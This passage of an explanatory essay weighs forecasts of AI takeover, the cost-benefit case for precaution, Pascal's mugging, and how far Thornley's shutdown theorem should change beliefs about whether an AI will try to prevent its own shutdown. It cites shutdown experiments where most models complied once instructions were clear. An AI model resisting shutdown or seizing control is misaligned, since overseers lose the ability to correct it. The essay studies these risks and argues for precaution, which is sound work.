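A newer survey by a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers were mostly not about the existential threat. The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about harms that are already happening.

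### Why the forecasts are hard to score

We can check a weather forecaster by taking all the days on which she gave a 10% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. We can't check forecasts of an AI takeover this way, because a takeover has not happened before and could happen only once in the relevant sense.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of takeover in each year and another gives 1%. A year without a takeover, which the first gave a probability of 90% and the second 99%, shifts the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. At that rate, it would take about 25 such years to shift the odds by a factor of ten. A takeover would be strong evidence for the first forecaster, but there might be no one left alive to use it.

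Many forecasts also have conditions. Christiano's 50/50 forecast assumed that AI development would continue as fast as possible, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if governments slowed development and no catastrophe followed. Forecasts also differ in the event they describe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, and on another occasion called 10% a reasonable estimate for extinction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he described such numbers as "just gut feelings".

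Predictions about the steps along the way are easier to score. Christiano told his interviewer there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If people agree in advance on what counts as superintelligence, they can check this in November 2027. Forecasters could make many such predictions, for example about how often the next model will resist a clearly worded shutdown request. A good record would be some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about takeover, but not a strong one, because skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting what an AI does outside a test.

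### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, because most people think that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. A company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Both rules rest on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, rather than on logic alone, and we can set a rule for AI in the same way.

A precaution is worth taking when

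(reduction in the probability of the loss) × (size of the loss) > cost of the precaution

Suppose that delaying the most powerful AI systems by a year would reduce the chance of a takeover from 5% to 4%, and that a takeover would kill half of the world's 8 billion people. The delay would then save 40 million lives on average. Suppose also that it would postpone medical advances that save 3 million lives a year. The delay would still be worth it, even if it reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. This argument doesn't require a proof that a takeover will happen, and it doesn't depend on the value of distant future generations. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point, that standard cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify a focus on the largest risks from AI.

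The case for waiting is stronger because people who wait too long can notice their mistake and go ahead, whereas people who have lost control to an AI can't correct anything. An unnecessary delay still does permanent harm, since the patients who die during it are lost for ever. Waiting has more value if people use the time to learn how great the danger is.

An argument of this form can be abused. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic unless you give him ten dollars. Even if you think there is only a one in ten billion chance that he can do it, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, so minimizing expected loss means paying him. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability from a poor model can outweigh everything else, anyone can justify any demand by inventing a large enough disaster.

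The case for precaution about AI doesn't depend on a tiny probability or an astronomical loss, since the example used 5% and the people now alive. The more serious objection is that the 5% is little better than a guess. This is partly right, but a poor estimate can be too low as well as too high. Suppose you are 90% sure that the arguments for danger are worthless, and you put the risk at 0.1% if they are worthless and 20% if they are sound. Your overall estimate should then be about 2%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the arguments are sound. To get a much lower figure, you would have to be much more than 90% sure, and it isn't clear what could justify that.

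The same reasoning applies to the dangers of precaution, which people who want to slow AI down sometimes forget. Christiano worries that if careful companies slow down while their security is weak, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. With that risk in mind, he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, and he thinks fixing their security would take at least several months, possibly six to twelve.

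Precautions can also have more ordinary drawbacks. Thorstad argues that some technical methods for making AI accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make the system worse at its job. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes AI risk seriously but complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

These costs belong on the right-hand side of the formula, and they rule out only some precautions. The left-hand side depends on how much a measure reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Even a 50% chance of takeover wouldn't justify a costly measure that did nothing to prevent it, while a 1% chance could justify many cheap measures that made it less likely. Thorstad himself recommends making shutdown requests and the reasons for them clear, which costs almost nothing.

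### How much a theorem should change your mind

Let A be the claim that a theorem's assumptions hold for a certain AI, and C the conclusion. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

A proof raises P(C given A) to 1 and leaves P(C given not A) alone, because the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in various ways, that it plans by reasoning backwards, and that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to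 happen after a press.

Here A is the claim that a particular AI satisfies these assumptions and prefers to keep running, and C is the claim that it will try to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose that before seeing the proof you had these probabilities:

| | Tries to prevent shutdown | Doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 12% | 8% |
| A is false | 8% | 72% |

You therefore gave C a probability of 20%. The proof rules out the 8% in the top right corner, and how to redistribute it depends on your evidence for A. If you had good independent evidence, such as measurements of the AI's preferences, A should stay at 20% and the whole 8% should move to the left, which raises C to 28%. If A was only a guess, you could delete the 8% and scale up everything else in proportion. C rises only to about 22%, and A falls to 13%, because you have learned that A implies something you doubted.

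Either way, the theorem can't raise your probability for C by more than 8 percentage points, which is the probability you had given to A being true and C false. Having a computer check the proof doesn't raise that limit. To raise your probability for C further, you would need evidence that A is true.

The shutdown experiments provide some evidence that most of the models either violate one of Thornley's assumptions or don't prefer to keep running, because they could have avoided the shutdown but complied once the instructions were clear. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when its owner asks. Developers could aim for the same behaviour by training an AI to object to tampering with the button, whatever the tampering would achieve. If the training worked, the theorem would no longer apply to that AI.
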